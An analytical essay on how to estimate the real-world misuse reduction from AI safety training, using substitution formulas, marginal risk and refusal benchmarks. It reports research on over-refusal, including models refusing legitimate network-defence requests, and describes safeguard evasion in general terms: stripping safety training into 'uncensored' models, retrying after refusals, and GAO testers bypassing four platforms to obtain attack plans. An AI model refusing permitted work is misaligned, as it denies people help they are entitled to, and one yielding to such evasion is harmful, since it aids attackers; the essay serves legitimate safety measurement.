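# Using differences in safety training between released AI models to estimate how much it reduces misuse

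## What safety training does and what is not known about it

Safety training, which some developers call refusal training, is the part of an AI model's training that makes the model itself decline harmful requests. Its purpose is to reduce misuse, meaning the use of a model to do something harmful that its developer or the law prohibits. A developer typically gives the model many requests it should decline, such as one for bomb-making instructions, and adjusts the model until it declines them reliably. When people find wordings that get past the training, the developer adds them to the next round. Nearly all leading models go through some version of this process, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks written for policymakers.

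As of December 2026, no published study appears to show how much misuse safety training prevents, meaning how much more would have followed if a developer had released the same model without it and changed nothing else. Researchers have plenty of evidence on how often models refuse under test, and some on how criminals use AI, but very little that connects the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the "limited evidence" on how well safeguards work in real use among the main difficulties for policymakers. An earlier update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), says this gap exists partly because models, safeguards and methods of attack all change before anyone can evaluate a safeguard under realistic conditions.

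The closest studies measure related effects rather than the effect of safety training alone. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, compared trends in reports of malicious internet addresses and cryptocurrency scams before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. At best, that design shows the effect of releasing ChatGPT with whatever safety training it had. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They concluded that "guardrails", along with the limits of criminal markets, are "having real effects" in holding back new kinds of harm, but they did not estimate the size of the effect or separate safety training from other safeguards.

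*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares three generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that anyone can download. Its maker, Stability AI, removed adult images from the training data of the second generation only. On Civitai, a site where people share such models and the pictures they make, searches for sexual content returned at least 179,000 results for the first generation, 128 for the second and at least 300,000 for the third. Kamachee and colleagues present this as an association, and note that changes in the models' design or in users' tastes may account for part of it. The comparison also concerns data filtering, which keeps a model from acquiring an ability, while safety training leaves the ability in place and teaches the model to refuse. Most of the search results are also sexual content in general, which is not necessarily misuse.

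### The layers of safeguards

Safety training is one of several safeguards on a commercial chatbot. The company may require an account, and may reserve some functions for customers whose identity it has checked. A separate program, the input filter, scans each request before the model receives it. The model then answers or refuses, and safety training influences which it does. An output filter scans the answer before the user sees it. Afterwards, the company can search its records for signs of abuse and ban the accounts responsible.

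DALL-E 2, the image generator that OpenAI released in April 2022, shows how much a company can do to prevent misuse without safety training in this sense. According to Kamachee and colleagues, OpenAI filtered the training data, blocked explicit prompts and the names of celebrities, filtered the finished images, required registration with a verified email address, and suspended suspicious users. The researchers know of no evidence that anyone succeeded in using DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people without their consent. If nobody did, these other measures prevented it.

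The layers overlap, which makes it harder to tell what any one of them achieves. In an invented example, safety training stops 90 of 100 harmful requests and an output filter stops 8 of the 10 remaining answers, so 2 reach the user. Without safety training, the model answers all 100 requests and the same filter stops 80 of the answers, so 20 reach the user. Safety training therefore keeps 18 harmful answers from reaching the user, although a count of refusals would credit it with 90. Even the figure of 18 assumes that the filter catches the same share of answers in both cases, which may well not be true.

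All this describes a closed model, which runs on its developer's computers and is available only through the developer's service or a partner's. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers produced by training that determine its behaviour, are available for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run it privately, and most of the layers no longer apply. The developer cannot ban accounts or limit access. A developer can release a filter with the weights, but the user can switch it off. Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images, which users could disable with a small edit to the code.

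Safety training is part of a model's weights, so it is included when the weights are released, but it is fairly easy to undo. A user can train the model further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing, then share the result as an "uncensored" model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, treats the release of weights as irreversible, partly because nobody can recall the copies or force a repair on them. Filtering the training data seems harder to undo, since a user then has to teach the model the missing ability.

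Safety training may still reduce misuse of open-weight models, even though users can remove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reasonably points out that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to do so, and that the concern is highly motivated people who have the skill. The value of safety training in these models depends largely on how much misuse comes from each group, which is an empirical question.

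### Why a refusal rate is not an effect

The usual test of safety training is to send a model a fixed list of harmful prompts and count the refusals. The resulting percentage measures the model's behaviour on that list, which is several steps removed from any real-world effect.

One trouble is that test prompts are not a sample of real requests. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 81% covered only risks that their designers had specified in advance, while 79% relied on pass-or-fail rates. They propose a partial correction, which weights the test result by how common each kind of request is in practice:

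calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They applied the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using a public collection of chatbot conversations to estimate how common each kind of request is. The model refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. Although these rates are similar, the formula gives about 1 answered request in 100,000 for self-harm and about 7 in 100,000 for hate, partly because hateful requests were nearly three times as common in the conversations. This estimate improves on the raw refusal rate, but it assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts, and it doesn't measure what happens after the model answers.

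Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied how users react to refusals in logs of real conversations with 15 models. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model will sometimes refuse a prompt and sometimes answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared what users did next in the two cases. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset that allowed a precise estimate, a refusal lowered the chance of another message from the user by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other 6, it made no detectable difference.

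One of those 6, a group of people using GPT-3.5 Turbo, is the most informative about misuse. Refusals often delayed these users rather than stopping them. After a refusal, 41% of their next messages were blank, which prompts the model to try again, and the new attempt frequently produced the content it had just refused. Of the messages that contained text, 78% repeated or escalated the original request. Someone who leaves after a refusal may have given up or may have switched to a different model (which economists call substitution). Kireyev's logs cannot distinguish the two, and they don't record whether anyone came to harm.

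Answers are also only loosely linked to harm. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that the same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why, and that the model usually cannot distinguish the two cases. Some refusals therefore prevent no harm. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, wrote requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that allowed for a justified exception. The 18 model configurations they tested refused 75.4% of these requests.

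A criminal who gets an answer from a model may gain little from it. Hughes and colleagues found that unskilled offenders had little use for AI coding tools because ready-made attack scripts served them better. In such cases, the model's uplift, or what it adds to what a person could do by other means, is close to zero, so refusing has little benefit. A refusal also may not end an operation that is under way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes threat actors who typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and who in one case used more than one AI model.

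*An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes a hypothetical developer that hires testers to attack its safeguards, estimates how much effort evasion takes, and enters the estimate into a quantitative model of uplift. This is a sensible way to organise the problem, but it requires a figure for how real offenders respond to extra effort, and the field lacks evidence on that.

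### Counterfactuals, confounders and natural experiments

Suppose a supermarket chain locks its razor blades in cabinets and wants to know how much theft the cabinets prevent. It needs to compare the number of thefts that occurred with the number the same shops would have had over the same months with the blades on open shelves. Nobody can observe the second number, called the counterfactual, because the shops did have cabinets.

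Comparing shops that have cabinets with shops that don't can be misleading, because managers probably asked for cabinets where theft was worst. The shops with cabinets may still lose more blades than the others, which would make it look as if cabinets encourage stealing. The local level of theft is a confounder because it affects both which shops have cabinets and how many blades disappear.

Now suppose every shop in the chain ordered cabinets, but the manufacturer ran short and supplied half the shops in March and the rest in September, following its lorry routes. Over the summer, theft in the shops still waiting gives a fair idea of what would have happened in the others without cabinets. This is a natural experiment, a difference that researchers did not assign but that can stand in for random assignment. The comparison works only if the lorry routes have nothing to do with theft, and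 it fails if the early shops also hired guards in March.

AI models present the same difficulty, with more factors involved. A popular and capable model attracts more misuse and may also receive stronger safety training, which would make the training look useless or even harmful. A cautious developer may train its models strictly and also ban more accounts, which would make the training look more effective than it is. Kireyev's data show how large such distortions can be. Among users of Koala-13b, an early research chatbot, the people it refused were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than the people it answered. But people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whether or not the model refuses. Once Kireyev allowed for what users had asked, the gap fell to 3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

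A developer can avoid most of this problem by training both models itself. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained two versions of one model that differed only in the style of safety training. They trained one to refuse and the other to give whatever help it safely could. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in the same respect but also in design, training data and general ability. Outsiders can normally make only this second kind of comparison. Even the more controlled comparison can't be used to measure directly the effect of having no safety training, because both versions had some.

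The best evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigns users to a model with safety training or one without it. Only the developer of a closed model can run such a trial on its own service, and it would have to answer dangerous requests on purpose. Kireyev notes that businesses that build products on another company's model cannot run such a trial either. They cannot adjust the model's refusals, and switching suppliers would also change the model's ability, style, speed and price. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to two versions of an open-weight model, but that would measure what volunteers are able to do rather than what offenders choose to do.

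Outsiders can use variation that developers and users have created for their own reasons. Developers differ in how strictly they train models available at the same time, and a single service may tighten or relax its safeguards from one month to the next. Many open-weight models also circulate both as the original and as an uncensored copy, and the two should be alike in most respects except their refusals.

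## Choosing which effect to estimate

Before comparing models, researchers have to decide which effect to estimate. Safety training can change how many harmful requests one model completes, how much misuse people carry out through one service, and how much misuse happens in total, by any means. These effects can differ greatly in size. For example, a model may refuse nearly every harmful request while total misuse stays almost the same.

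### From requests to total misuse

Some people try again after a refusal, as users in Kireyev's logs did. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and everyone makes up to five tries, each with an independent 10% chance of success, about 41% of people eventually get what they want. The model therefore stops only 59% of people from misusing the service. Some of the people it stops will turn to another model or manage without AI, so the effect on total misuse is smaller still.

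Refusal counts are a poor guide even to which safeguard caused the refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that refusals credited to a separate filter may come from the model itself.

Tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit, show that safety training could greatly reduce how many harmful requests a model fulfills but reduce total misuse much less. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its test of hacking ability. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks and was only a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 in ability. A hacker whom Claude refused could have switched to GLM-5.2 and lost little capability, so the number of attacks that Claude's refusals prevented depends on how many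 hackers switched, which no test of Claude can measure.

### A formula for the net reduction

A simple formula connects what happens on one service to total misuse:

net reduction = M × b × (1 − s × q)

- M is the number of attempts at misuse on the service. One attempt may involve many requests.
- b is the share of attempts that the safeguards stop.
- s is the share of stopped users who succeed elsewhere.
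- q is the harm they do with the substitute, relative to the harm they would have done with the original model.

One unit of harm is the average harm from one successful attempt on the service. In an example with invented values, safeguards stop 6,000 of 10,000 attempts (b = 0.6). Of the people behind those 6,000 attempts, 4,200 succeed elsewhere (s = 0.7) and each does 0.8 units of harm (q = 0.8), for a total of 3,360 units. The net reduction is 6,000 − 3,360 = 2,640 units, or 26%, while a study confined to the service would report 60%.

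If a near-perfect substitute is easy to find, the net reduction almost disappears. With s = 0.95 and q = 1, the same safeguards still stop 6,000 attempts but prevent only 300 units of harm, or 3%. The value of q can exceed 1 because an uncensored model may help with later steps that the original would have refused. If s × q is greater than 1, the safeguards increase total harm.

For the formula to apply to safety training alone, b should include only attempts that would have succeeded without that training. In the earlier example of a model with an output filter, that was 18 in 100 attempts, not 90.

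An average value of s can also mislead, because some users have more alternatives than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates sophisticated adversaries, who can pursue other routes to a capability, from opportunists, who have few. Suppose 600 of the 6,000 stopped users are skilled criminals who do ten times the usual harm, and all of them find a substitute. Two-thirds of the other 5,400 also succeed elsewhere. The overall s is still 0.7, but the safeguards prevent 33% of the harm that the stopped users would have done, compared with 44% when everyone is equally harmful. Where the data allow, it's better to apply the formula to each group separately and add the results.

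### One developer acting alone, or all closed services together

The value of s depends on what other developers do. If one developer strengthens its safeguards while its rivals stay lax, the people it stops can switch to another commercial chatbot, perhaps in a few minutes. If all closed services strengthen their safeguards together, those people need an open-weight model or a method without AI, and some won't manage it. If s falls from 0.7 to 0.4 as a result, with b and q unchanged, the net reduction rises from 2,640 to 4,080 units, or 41% of attempts.

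Adding up the effects of developers acting alone therefore understates what they can do together. Suppose three services each receive 10,000 attempts. Each would prevent 2,640 units if it acted while the others stayed lax, for a sum of 7,920. If all three acted together, they would prevent 12,240.

The same reasoning applies when a developer removes safety training. If every other service keeps its own, the one that drops it may attract people whom the others have refused, and misuse of that service will then grow by more than its existing users account for. A study of a single service estimates the effect of one developer's choice, given what its rivals were doing at the time. Applying that estimate to the whole industry requires an assumption about s.

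Anthropic, the developer of Claude, makes a version of this argument about catastrophic risks. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that, for society, "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", which one company cannot control. The policy separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, accept that the collective action problem is real but worry that other companies will use the policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

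Even if all closed services cooperated, people could still use open-weight models. Government oversight may not cover these models either, since the voluntary American review of new models apparently excludes them, according to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). A realistic estimate for closed services acting together should therefore keep s well above zero for any misuse that open-weight models can support.

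### What the formula leaves out

Some people never try to misuse a service because they expect it to refuse or ban them. They are missing from M, so the formula omits the harm that safeguards prevent by deterring them. If 2,000 such people would otherwise have succeeded on the service, and 20% of them succeed elsewhere with q = 0.8, deterrence prevents another 1,680 units of harm. But absence from a service is weak evidence of deterrence, since some people who expect a refusal use an uncensored model instead.

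The formula also has no place for time. A person who fails to find a substitute this month may find one next year, so s grows with the period that a study covers. Commey models this for decisions about whether to release a model's weights, and the same mathematics can describe people whom a service has stopped. If they find substitutes at a constant rate of λ per year, the share who have found one after t years is

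s(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated adversaries is 0.95 per year, which implies an average wait of about 13 months. At that rate, the earlier example, with b = 0.6 and q = 0.8, gives a net reduction of 31% of attempts after one year and 15% after three. A one-year study would therefore find about twice the effect of a three-year study of the same safeguards.

Much of the effect of safeguards on closed models may be delay of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, with the gap shrinking. Delay can still be valuable if defenders use the time, for example to fix software before attackers can exploit it. Commey adds that restricting a model can also delay defenders, and may delay them longer than attackers if attackers have better access to substitutes.

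Leaving out detection could change the answer more than any other omission. A company can monitor people who use its service, ban them and sometimes report them. It can't do this once they move to a model running on their own computer. Suppose that, without safety training, the company would have caught 30% of the 6,000 stopped attempts before they caused harm. Those attempts would have caused 4,200 units of harm instead of 6,000. Since the stopped users still do 3,360 units of harm elsewhere, the net reduction in harm falls from 2,640 to 840. If the company would have caught more than 44%, safety training would increase total misuse.

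This calculation is deliberately pessimistic. A refused request is a warning sign, and the company can investigate the person who sent it. Many people will also stay on the service after a refusal, where the company can keep monitoring them. Still, the calculation shows why an estimate of the effect of safety training should account for what monitoring would have achieved without that training.

### Marginal risk

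Marginal risk is the idea that a model's danger depends on the alternatives to it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defined it for open-weight models as the extra risk from intentional misuse, beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search. The paper appeared during a dispute over whether developers should release model weights at all. Critics could point to a model that gave accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and supporters could reply that the same information was already on the internet.

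To make such disputes easier to settle, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step assessment. An analyst first identifies the threat and who would carry it out, then establishes how much risk exists without open-weight models and what defences are already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence of what the models add, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six was enough on its own to show that open-weight models had increased the risk, though they did not conclude that the six were wrong.

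They reached different conclusions in their two worked cases. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because they knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open-weight models for this purpose, attackers already had similar tools, and defenders could use the models too. That judgement was about early 2024, and SaferAI's results for GLM-5.2 are a good reason not to assume it still holds.

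The other case was non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery (NSII), meaning AI-made sexual images of real people without their consent. Here too there were alternatives, since people had long used Photoshop and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Kapoor and colleagues still found clear harm from open-weight image models. Users could adapt these models to depict a particular person and share the adapted versions, which people with no special skill could then use. An alternative that is slower or harder to use has a low s, a low q or both, so its existence does not make the marginal risk small.

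In the formula, 1 − s × q represents marginal risk, the share of harm from a successful attempt that would not have happened by other means.

Later work has shown that the estimated effect depends heavily on the baseline, meaning the alternatives a model is compared with. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical rates and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a similar method to attacks such as phishing and ransomware. Other assessments compare a new model with the models already available. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss and, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, concluded that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones.

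*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) warns that comparing each release with existing models can make it look safe even as the total risk becomes unacceptable. If ten successive models each raise the risk by 5% over the previous one, the total risk rises by 63%.

The right baseline for a study of safety training depends on the question. When one developer acts alone, the baseline should include existing models, because someone refused by one chatbot can use any other model already available. A baseline without AI suits the more ambitious question of how much misuse would fall if no model, open or closed, would help.

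Companies have also begun to use marginal risk to decide how strong their own safeguards should be. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models in their safety policies. In some cases, a company could relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. OpenAI's policy allowed this only if the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully increase and OpenAI's safeguards remained stronger than the rival's.

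Williams and colleagues list conditions under which relaxing safeguards in this way would leave total misuse unchanged: offenders would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two questionable and the last unlikely to hold. If offenders don't know about the alternative or find it hard to use, s is below 1. Combining models is a more serious problem for the formula, which treats other models purely as replacements. If an offender needs two models for different parts of an operation, a refusal by either may stop it, even when the other is freely available.

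### Total misuse or misuse through one service

The best argument for estimating the effect on total misuse is that misuse harms victims and the public whichever model is used. A woman whose classmate makes a sexual image of her is no better off if he had to use a different program. Refusals also have drawbacks, including that models turn down some justified requests, and it makes little sense to accept these if the misuse just moves elsewhere. A developer judged only on misuse of its own service could score well by pushing offenders onto models that nobody monitors.

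The effect on misuse through one service is easier to estimate than the effect on total misuse, because a developer can count bans and harmful conversations on its own service, while much of total misuse happens where no one is counting. It also depends less on what rivals do, which makes it a fairer basis for comparing developers or tracking one over time.

There is also a moral case for it. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* compares AI developers to a laboratory with poor security that might start a pandemic, and argues that a second careless laboratory would not excuse the first. Williams and colleagues give a legal analogy in which a worker develops a disease after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each company could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold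 all of them liable.

Estimates of total misuse could also affect what they measure. If a developer learns that most of the people it stops succeed elsewhere, it may relax its safeguards. That would raise s for every other developer, making their safeguards appear less useful too. Williams and colleagues describe this as a possible "race to the bottom".

These are good reasons to hold each developer responsible for its own service, but a study of how much harm safety training prevents should estimate the effect on total misuse rather than on misuse of one service. Since M × b is much easier to estimate than s or q, the study should report it separately, and state whether the result assumes one developer acting alone or several acting together. Readers can then update the result as the alternatives change. If a capable uncensored model appeared and s rose from 0.7 to 0.9, the 6,000 stopped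 attempts in the first example would reduce misuse by a net 1,680 units instead of 2,640.

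## Measuring how much safeguards differ between models

Researchers who compare AI models have to measure the strength of each model's safeguards themselves. The ideal measure is b, the share of misuse attempts that the safeguards stop. Outside researchers can't observe b because they don't see the attempts, so they send the models harmful requests of their own and grade the answers.

Careless grading has a cost. In a simple comparison across models, random error in the scores makes safeguards look less effective than they are. The estimated effect shrinks by the factor

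variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

If the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the random measurement errors have a standard deviation of 10, the estimated effect will be about four-fifths (400/500) of the real one. Errors that favour one kind of model are worse because they can bias the estimate upward or downward.

### Choosing and repeating requests

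The requests should resemble the misuse that the study will count. The list also needs harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three requests for help with protein design. The task stays the same within a set, but the protein comes from a harmless source in one request, a dangerous pathogen in another, and a tightly controlled pathogen or toxin in the third. They sent every request to 19 models five times. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Kimi K2.6 had the highest rate, and because a third of the requests were harmless, it must have refused more than 80% of those. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh in overall refusals but had the largest gap between its refusal rates for the riskiest and the harmless requests, at 79 percentage points.

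Even the riskiest of these requests described legitimate research, so refusing them was not clearly right. Weidener and colleagues therefore added 15 requests with no defensive or medical purpose, which any well-trained model should refuse. Seven models refused in all 75 trials and three refused in just one, which is the kind of wide spread a natural experiment needs.

A language model's output is partly random, so testing each request only once can mislead. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models 20 times each, varying how random the output was. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different verdicts on different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single response matched the verdict from many runs 92.5% of the time.

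Errors of this size partly cancel out over hundreds of requests, so the better reason to repeat requests in testing is that users repeat them. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of an answer on each try became 41% over five tries. A model that always answers the same tenth of requests and refuses the rest would get the same score in a single round of testing, but after five tries its users would still have answers to only 10% of their requests.

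Models can also give way later in a conversation on tasks they first refused. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tests agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Claude Opus 4.6 at first refused 76% of the harmful tasks and later gave way on 8% of those, so it kept refusing about 70% of all the harmful tasks. GPT-4o at first refused 57% and gave way on more than a quarter of those, so it kept refusing less than 43%. Counting these later failures widens the gap between the two models from 19 points to at least 27. Mistral Large 3 eventually gave way on 60% of the tasks it had first refused.

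### Grading the answers

Many answers fall between refusal and full help. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models often responded to the riskiest requests by hedging and then helping, a pattern that counting refusals would miss.

A model's compliance score can depend heavily on the cut-off for counting an answer as harmful. *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) tested five open-weight models on seven kinds of harm and graded each answer from 1 to 5 by how much harmful guidance it gave. The models counted as complying with 50% of requests for help exploiting workers when the cut-off was 3, but with only 6% when it was 4. The order of the seven kinds of harm stayed broadly the same, so rankings may be less sensitive to the cut-off than absolute levels are.

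Graders, which are usually other language models, also disagree. A second model regraded 140 answers from Bugaud's study and gave the same yes-or-no verdict on 95%. In Larsen's study, changing the grader lowered the share of requests with inconsistent verdicts from 32% to 27% for the same model.

Accuracy also complicates the measurement, since a wrong answer may be of no use to an offender. *The Safety Divide*, a study by ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, included a request for the addresses of synagogues and nearby gun shops. Google's Gemma-3 complied, but nearly all the addresses it gave were wrong. ADL counted such answers as harmful because the model had supplied them readily. That is reasonable for measuring whether a model complies, but it overstates how much the answers would have helped an attacker.

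ADL's scoring shows other pitfalls. ADL searched answers for words such as "bomb" and "fraud", which can also appear in a warning. It gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b 0.99 out of 1, partly because the model refused nearly everything, and left it out of most of the results for that reason. GPT-5 scored 0.75, below the older GPT-4o's 0.94. ADL suggests the lower score may reflect GPT-5's training to give safe partial answers, in which case GPT-5 may not be more dangerous than GPT-4o.

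It's better to record a model's willingness to help and the quality of its help as two numbers, and to use only willingness as the dose. If the dose included accuracy, a weak model that tried to help with a weapon but got the chemistry wrong would get a high safeguard score without any safety training. Ability is a confounder that the comparison has to deal with separately. The quality score helps to show how much harm an answer could do.

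### The Tech Against Terrorism pilot

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports one of the few tests built around a particular group of offenders. The London-based non-profit graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. The requests covered 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of terrorist misuse it had catalogued.

The models refused outright in 57% of responses. In another 15% they opened with a refusal and then supplied the content, so a grader who read only the opening could have reported a 72% refusal rate. About a third of responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds.

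Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, from the United Arab Emirates, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. Two Mistral models ranked near the bottom, as did two open-weight models whose safety training had been removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Whether a model was open or closed did not predict its rank. This is useful for a natural experiment because it suggests that models of the same type differ in how strong their safeguards are.

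The pilot is large enough to distinguish the models with the highest refusal rates from those with the lowest, but too small to rank models with similar rates. It averaged about 92 responses per model, so a refusal rate near 57% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, even if all the responses are independent. Testers also made only one attempt per request, in English, and Tech Against Terrorism reasonably treats the results as a lower limit on the risk.

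Wording affected the results as much as many differences between models might. When testers changed only the stated purpose of a request, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. A model's average score therefore depends on the mix of stated purposes testers chose. Nobody seems to know what mix real terrorists use, though they presumably don't always say they are planning an attack.

### The GAO covert tests

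In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, posed as ordinary users of the four most popular AI platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a mass-casualty bombing or an attack on the electrical grid.

According to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), investigators' requests triggered safeguards on all four platforms, which denied requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators got past the safeguards each time using common techniques, and each platform produced a plan in under 12 hours. GAO judged all four plans viable after research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It found that the platforms could assemble existing information in hours, work that would otherwise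 take weeks or months.

Investigators ran the test once on each platform and did not disclose which platform produced which plan, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). One successful attempt proves that a platform's safeguards can fail against a persistent tester, but it shows very little about how often they fail. Even a platform that stops 95% of such attempts would fail a single test one time in 20.

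The four results are more informative together. If the chance of success was the same on every platform and below 47%, four successes in four tests would happen less than 5% of the time. So the safeguards as a group probably do not stop the great majority of attempts by people with GAO's skill and patience.

The GAO tests wouldn't show how much safeguards differ between models, though, even if we knew the platforms' names. All four platforms got the same result, and each was tested on only one of the scenarios. A more useful version would test every platform many times on both scenarios and record how many hours of work each success took. Safeguards that take ten hours to bypass may prevent much more misuse than those that take ten minutes, because many offenders will give up in between.

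Services do differ in tests where nobody tries hard to evade the safeguards. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots the way teenagers planning violence might use them. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks*, a report from a military news site, gives refusal rates of 68% for Claude and 54% for Snapchat's My AI, the two that refused most reliably. Safeguards may differ greatly in their effect on casual offenders but much less in their effect on skilled ones. A study should therefore score each service once with plain requests and once with skilled testers, then apply the first score to casual offenders and the second to skilled ones.

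### Why one overall score misleads

A model's average compliance rate can differ greatly from its rate in a particular domain. In Bugaud's study, each of the five models received 20 harmful requests in each of seven domains, with every request sent three times. Gemma 3 complied with 44% of them overall, but with 8% of requests about human trafficking and 93% of requests to design surveillance systems. Llama 3.3, the strictest of the five, complied with none of the requests about environmental crime but 52% of those about surveillance.

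The overall figure for Gemma 3 weights every domain equally, but real offenders have no reason to spread their requests evenly across domains. The model would comply with 16.5% of harmful requests if 90% of them were about trafficking and 10% about surveillance, but with 84.5% if those proportions were reversed.

Differences between domains accounted for 36% of the variation in Bugaud's results, and differences between models for 15%. A further 24% came from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular requests, so a strict model may not be equally strict about everything. Compliance could also vary widely within a domain. In the study of labour abuses, it ranged from 0% for exploiting migrants to 84% for monitoring workers.

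Some of these percentages should be treated with caution because Gemma 3 was also the main grader, so it graded its own answers. Bugaud also chose the domains partly to bring out differences between harms that have dedicated criminal laws and harms that don't, and some surveillance requests may describe things that are legal in many places. The pilot by Tech Against Terrorism found a similar pattern within a narrower subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of requests about several other kinds of weapon.

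Researchers should measure each model's safeguards against the specific harm they are studying. A study that counts trafficking cases should use each model's safety score on trafficking, because a general safety score could rank the models in the wrong order. If a model has strong safeguards against one harm and weak ones against another, researchers can also compare the two kinds of misuse on the same service, where the users, the price and the model's general popularity are the same.

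### Over-refusal and who remains

Strict models also refuse legitimate requests, a problem researchers call over-refusal. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study, measured it with 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend computer networks against professional hackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, though all of them came from defenders. The refusal rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3.

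Models often refused important work, including 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but they refused none about reading system logs. They refused 21.8% of requests in which the user claimed to be authorised, compared with 11.6% of the others. These figures may not describe current services well, because the models are from 2024 and Campbell and colleagues counted vague or deflecting answers as refusals.

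Over-refusal matters to a study of misuse because it changes who uses each service. If one model keeps refusing a network defender's requests, the defender may move to a laxer one. That would fit Kireyev's finding that users sent fewer further messages after some refusals, although the logs don't show whether anyone left a service for good.

Such departures can distort any measure of misuse per user. In an invented example, a service has 100,000 legitimate users and 1,000 who misuse it. After it tightens its safeguards, 30% of the legitimate users leave, but only 10% of those misusing it do. The number of people misusing the service falls from 1,000 to 900, but their share of all users rises from 1.0% to 1.3%. Researchers who looked only at shares would conclude that the safeguards had made misuse worse. Even if people misusing the service left at a higher rate than legitimate users, shares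 would understate the benefit, because the total number of users would fall too. Researchers should therefore measure total misuse as well as misuse per user.

The effects of strictness may be hard to separate from those of over-refusal. Pattison and colleagues cite work by Cui and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.89 between the safety scores of 32 models and how often they refused harmless requests. If misuse is lower on strict services, part of the reason may be that over-refusal leaves them with fewer users of every kind. Grok 4.20's results in *RefusalBench* suggest that strictness and over-refusal don't always go together, and models like it are especially valuable for comparison.

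Campbell and colleagues also raise the possibility that refusals make attacks more damaging by slowing down defenders. Attackers can use models without safety training, while defenders often have to use the strict ones their employers approve. A count of misuse would not measure this effect, because the damage could rise even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

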